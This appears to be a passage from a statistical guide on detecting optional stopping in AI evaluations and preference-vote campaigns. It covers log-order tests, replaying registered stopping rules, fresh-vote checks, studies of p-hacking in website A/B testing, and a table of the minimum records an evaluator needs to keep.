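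A checker can get stronger evidence from the same log by looking at the order of all the votes, not just the last one. Suppose A wins 273 of 500 votes, a lead of 46. A collector who checks after every vote and stops at the first significant lead always stops when A's lead is larger than ever before. If the votes came in a random order, a final lead of $L$ after $n$ votes would be a new record with probability $L/n$, here 9.2%, while the last vote would go to A with probability 54.6%. Under outcome-blind stopping, five independent comparisons with this score would all end on a record lead with probability about 1 in 150,000, and all end on a vote for A with probability 4.9%.

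Neither version works well when the collector checks only after each batch. In the comparison where A went from 270 of 500 votes to 325 of 600, A won 55% of the last hundred votes, close to its 54.2% of the total. The final vote was one of those hundred, so it gives almost no evidence of why collection ended.

The test can also give a false alarm if the trials aren't exchangeable. A benchmark with its easy items at the end will produce too many final successes regardless of how the evaluator stops. Random ordering, which AISI requires for optstop, fixes this, but a model update or a change of judges partway through can still cause a false alarm. When agents run in parallel, hard tasks often take longer, so a log sorted by finishing time may end with a string of failures. And if eight runs were still in progress when the evaluator saw the decisive result, the last run to start isn't the one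 that triggered the stop, so the checker needs to know when each result became visible.

### Comparing the plan with the records

With full access, a checker can compare what the evaluator planned with what the evaluator did, starting with simple counts. A benchmark of 500 items with five trials each should have 2,500 trials in its log. If each trial uses about 40,000 tokens, the model provider should have charged for roughly 100 million tokens. A bill for 160 million suggests that somebody ran the benchmark more than once, though crashes, debugging and other projects on the same account could also explain the difference. Timestamped usage records can help distinguish these explanations. Similarly, if 1,400 judges were paid for votes but the file contains only 1,100 votes, some votes may have been left out.

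The checker can then replay the stated rule on the log in its original order to see where collection should have ended. In the registered example from the previous section, looks come every 220 votes and stopping requires a lead of 70. If the log ends after 512 votes with A ahead by 72, the evaluator stopped between planned looks, when collection should have continued to 660. Continuing past 440 votes when B had the required lead would also break the rule. A log that ends exactly where the rule requires, with no gaps in its trial numbers, is good evidence that the evaluator followed the plan.

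A replay can count in an evaluator's favour even when there was no plan. If A's lead was significant after 150 votes and the evaluator kept going to 1,000, the evaluator evidently wasn't stopping at the first significant result. Finding an undeclared rule that fits the stopping point is weaker evidence that the evaluator used that rule, because a checker who tries enough thresholds and spacings can find a fit for almost any log.

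New votes can show how much the stop inflated the score. After the campaign ends, evaluators collect a fixed number of new votes under the same conditions and compare A's share of them with its share at the stop. In the earlier example with a look at 500 votes, campaigns that stop there average 56.5% if A's true win rate is 55%, so A's share should drop by about 1.5 points on average in the new votes. One campaign is not enough to detect that drop, because the share in 500 new votes has a standard error of 2.2 points. Detecting it with 90% power takes about 35 stopped campaigns, each with 500 new votes. If the true win rate is 52%, the average drop is 3.6 points and about five campaigns are enough.

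A drop in the score doesn't prove that the result triggered the stop. A team that always collects 500 votes but publishes only significant wins would see the same drop when it collected more. The score may also drop because the new votes come from different judges or different kinds of prompt. The fresh-data check is best for estimating the error in the published score, whatever caused it, and the logs are better evidence of the cause.

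### How common optional stopping is

The best-known estimate comes from *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, a 2012 survey of academic psychologists in the United States by John, Loewenstein and Prelec. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. Most respondents admitted that they had at some time checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Far fewer admitted to stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for.

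Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that some of the questions were ambiguous, and that having done something once is different from doing it regularly. For example, if 60% of researchers had each done it in one study out of twenty, only 3% of studies would be affected. Their own survey, which also asked how often researchers did these things, produced much lower estimates. Someone who had followed a proper sequential plan could also answer yes to the question about collecting more data.

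Records of commercial website tests provide evidence of what experimenters did, rather than what they remember doing. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and compares how they respond. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) uses daily records from Optimizely, a testing platform whose customers could watch their results and stop whenever they liked. The initial sample was 9,214 tests that began in April 2014. Excluding apparent trial runs, tests that had stopped receiving traffic and tests that lacked the necessary information left 2,101 tests from 916 accounts.

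Unlike a collection of final p-values, the daily records include the days when people looked at a result and kept the test running. Berman and colleagues could therefore check whether the chance of stopping jumped when the displayed confidence (one minus a one-sided p-value) reached a round number. Results at 89.4% and 89.6% are almost identical, but the dashboard rounded the first to 89% and the second to 90%. The data also showed a habit of ending tests after whole weeks, but neither that habit nor good planning would easily explain a jump in stopping between those two results.

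They found a jump in stopping at 90% confidence, where the odds of stopping on a given day rose by a factor of roughly five to eight in the models with the clearest results. They estimated that 57% of the experimenters whose tests came near 90% were responding to the threshold. Stopping in response to it raised the share of false discoveries among those experimenters' significant results from 33% to 42%. The evidence for a jump at 95% was weaker. For tests in which the new page was losing, they found a jump only at the strictest confidence level, so experimenters seemed quicker to stop when the new page was winning.

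The estimated jump at 90% depends on the choice of window and curve. Berman and colleagues tried 15 widths for the window around the threshold and two shapes for the curve, which gave 29 usable estimates. Nine had p-values below 0.10, and four of those were below 0.05. Each estimate also depends on few stops. The window of one percentage point on each side contains 1,663 test-days, which would include about 46 stops at the data's average rate of 2.8% a day. A revision dated December 2018, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, raised the 57% estimate to 73% and lowered the false discovery figure from 42% to 40%. A change of 16 points with the same number of tests suggests that the share can't be estimated very precisely from these data.

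*A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), a working paper by Miller and Hosanagar, reached the opposite conclusion about another platform. It covers 2,482 tests that 245 companies ran between 2014 and 2017. The platform's dashboard moved a result from "pending" to "actionable" once its p-value fell below 0.05, which gave people a reason to stop there. Miller and Hosanagar fitted a smooth curve to the final p-values and checked for an excess just below 0.05. They found none at any of three window widths, nor when they used the smallest of the eight p-values on each dashboard.

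To find out what they could have missed, they replayed the daily logs, picked some tests at random, and ended each one on the first day its p-value was below 0.05. Their method detected this stopping about 20% of the time when they stopped 10% of the tests this way, 76% of the time at 20%, and at least 95% of the time at 30%. Only 29.9% of the tests ever had a p-value below 0.05 at a daily check, so an experimenter trying to stop on significance would usually have had no chance to do so.

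*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, revised 2025) analyzed 2,270 tests from 242 companies. It found "essentially no evidence" of p-hacking at several significance thresholds, or across the more than 16,000 p-values for every outcome on the dashboard.

Differences in the customers and in the outcomes studied may explain part of the disagreement. Optimizely had a free tier for at least some of the period, while the other platform's customers all paid and may also have known more statistics. Berman and colleagues studied whether visitors clicked anywhere on the page, while Miller and Hosanagar mostly studied whether they bought something, where a false positive costs money.

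The two studies also looked for different behaviour. If the chance of stopping on an ordinary day is 1%, an eightfold rise in the odds brings it to about 7.5%. Most tests would still be running the next day, and their p-values could drift away from the threshold before anyone stopped them. Miller and Hosanagar's simulated experimenters always stopped immediately, so their method might miss a weaker tendency like the one Berman and colleagues reported, even if it were widespread. But their results make it unlikely that many companies on their platform were stopping as soon as they saw significance.

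*False Discovery in A/B Testing*, an analysis of 2,766 website tests on a commercial platform, estimates that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level are false. It attributes this mostly to the roughly 70% of effects that are truly zero, rather than to optional stopping. When so many of the tested changes have no effect, even tests with a fixed sample size would produce many false positives.

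None of these figures is an estimate for AI evaluations or preference datasets. A retailer that stops a test too early mostly misleads itself and bears the loss. A developer testing prompts for its own product is in a similar position, but one that publishes a win rate may benefit from an error that harms only its readers. It therefore has a motive to stop early that most of the website owners lacked, though this doesn't show how often developers act on it.

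### The minimum log

An outside checker can't tell from a list of votes when the evaluator looked at the results, or from a list of reported runs which runs went unreported. The evaluator therefore needs to keep at least the following records alongside the registered plan.

| Record | Use to a checker |
|---|---|
| A serial number for each trial or vote, assigned before it starts | Gaps reveal deleted trials |
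| The time each trial started and the time its result became visible | Puts the results in the order the evaluator saw them |
| The item, model version, settings and judge (under a code name) | Shows whether the trials are comparable and which ones share a prompt or judge |
| Every raw outcome, including ties, crashes and exclusions, with reasons | Lets the checker recalculate the score under the planned exclusions |
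| Every look: when it happened, who or what saw the results, and what they saw | Gives the number of opportunities to stop |
| Every decision to stop, continue or extend, with the reason written at the time | Allows a comparison with the stated rule |
| All other campaigns with the same models and items, including abandoned ones | Reveals selection and restarts |
| The provider's usage records or the judges' payment records | Tests whether the log is complete |

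Of the records needed to detect this, evaluators are most likely to lack the one showing when someone looked at the interim results. A live dashboard makes looking easy, so it should log each time someone opens it. Publishing a hash of the log every day would also make it practically impossible to change earlier entries unnoticed once the result is known.
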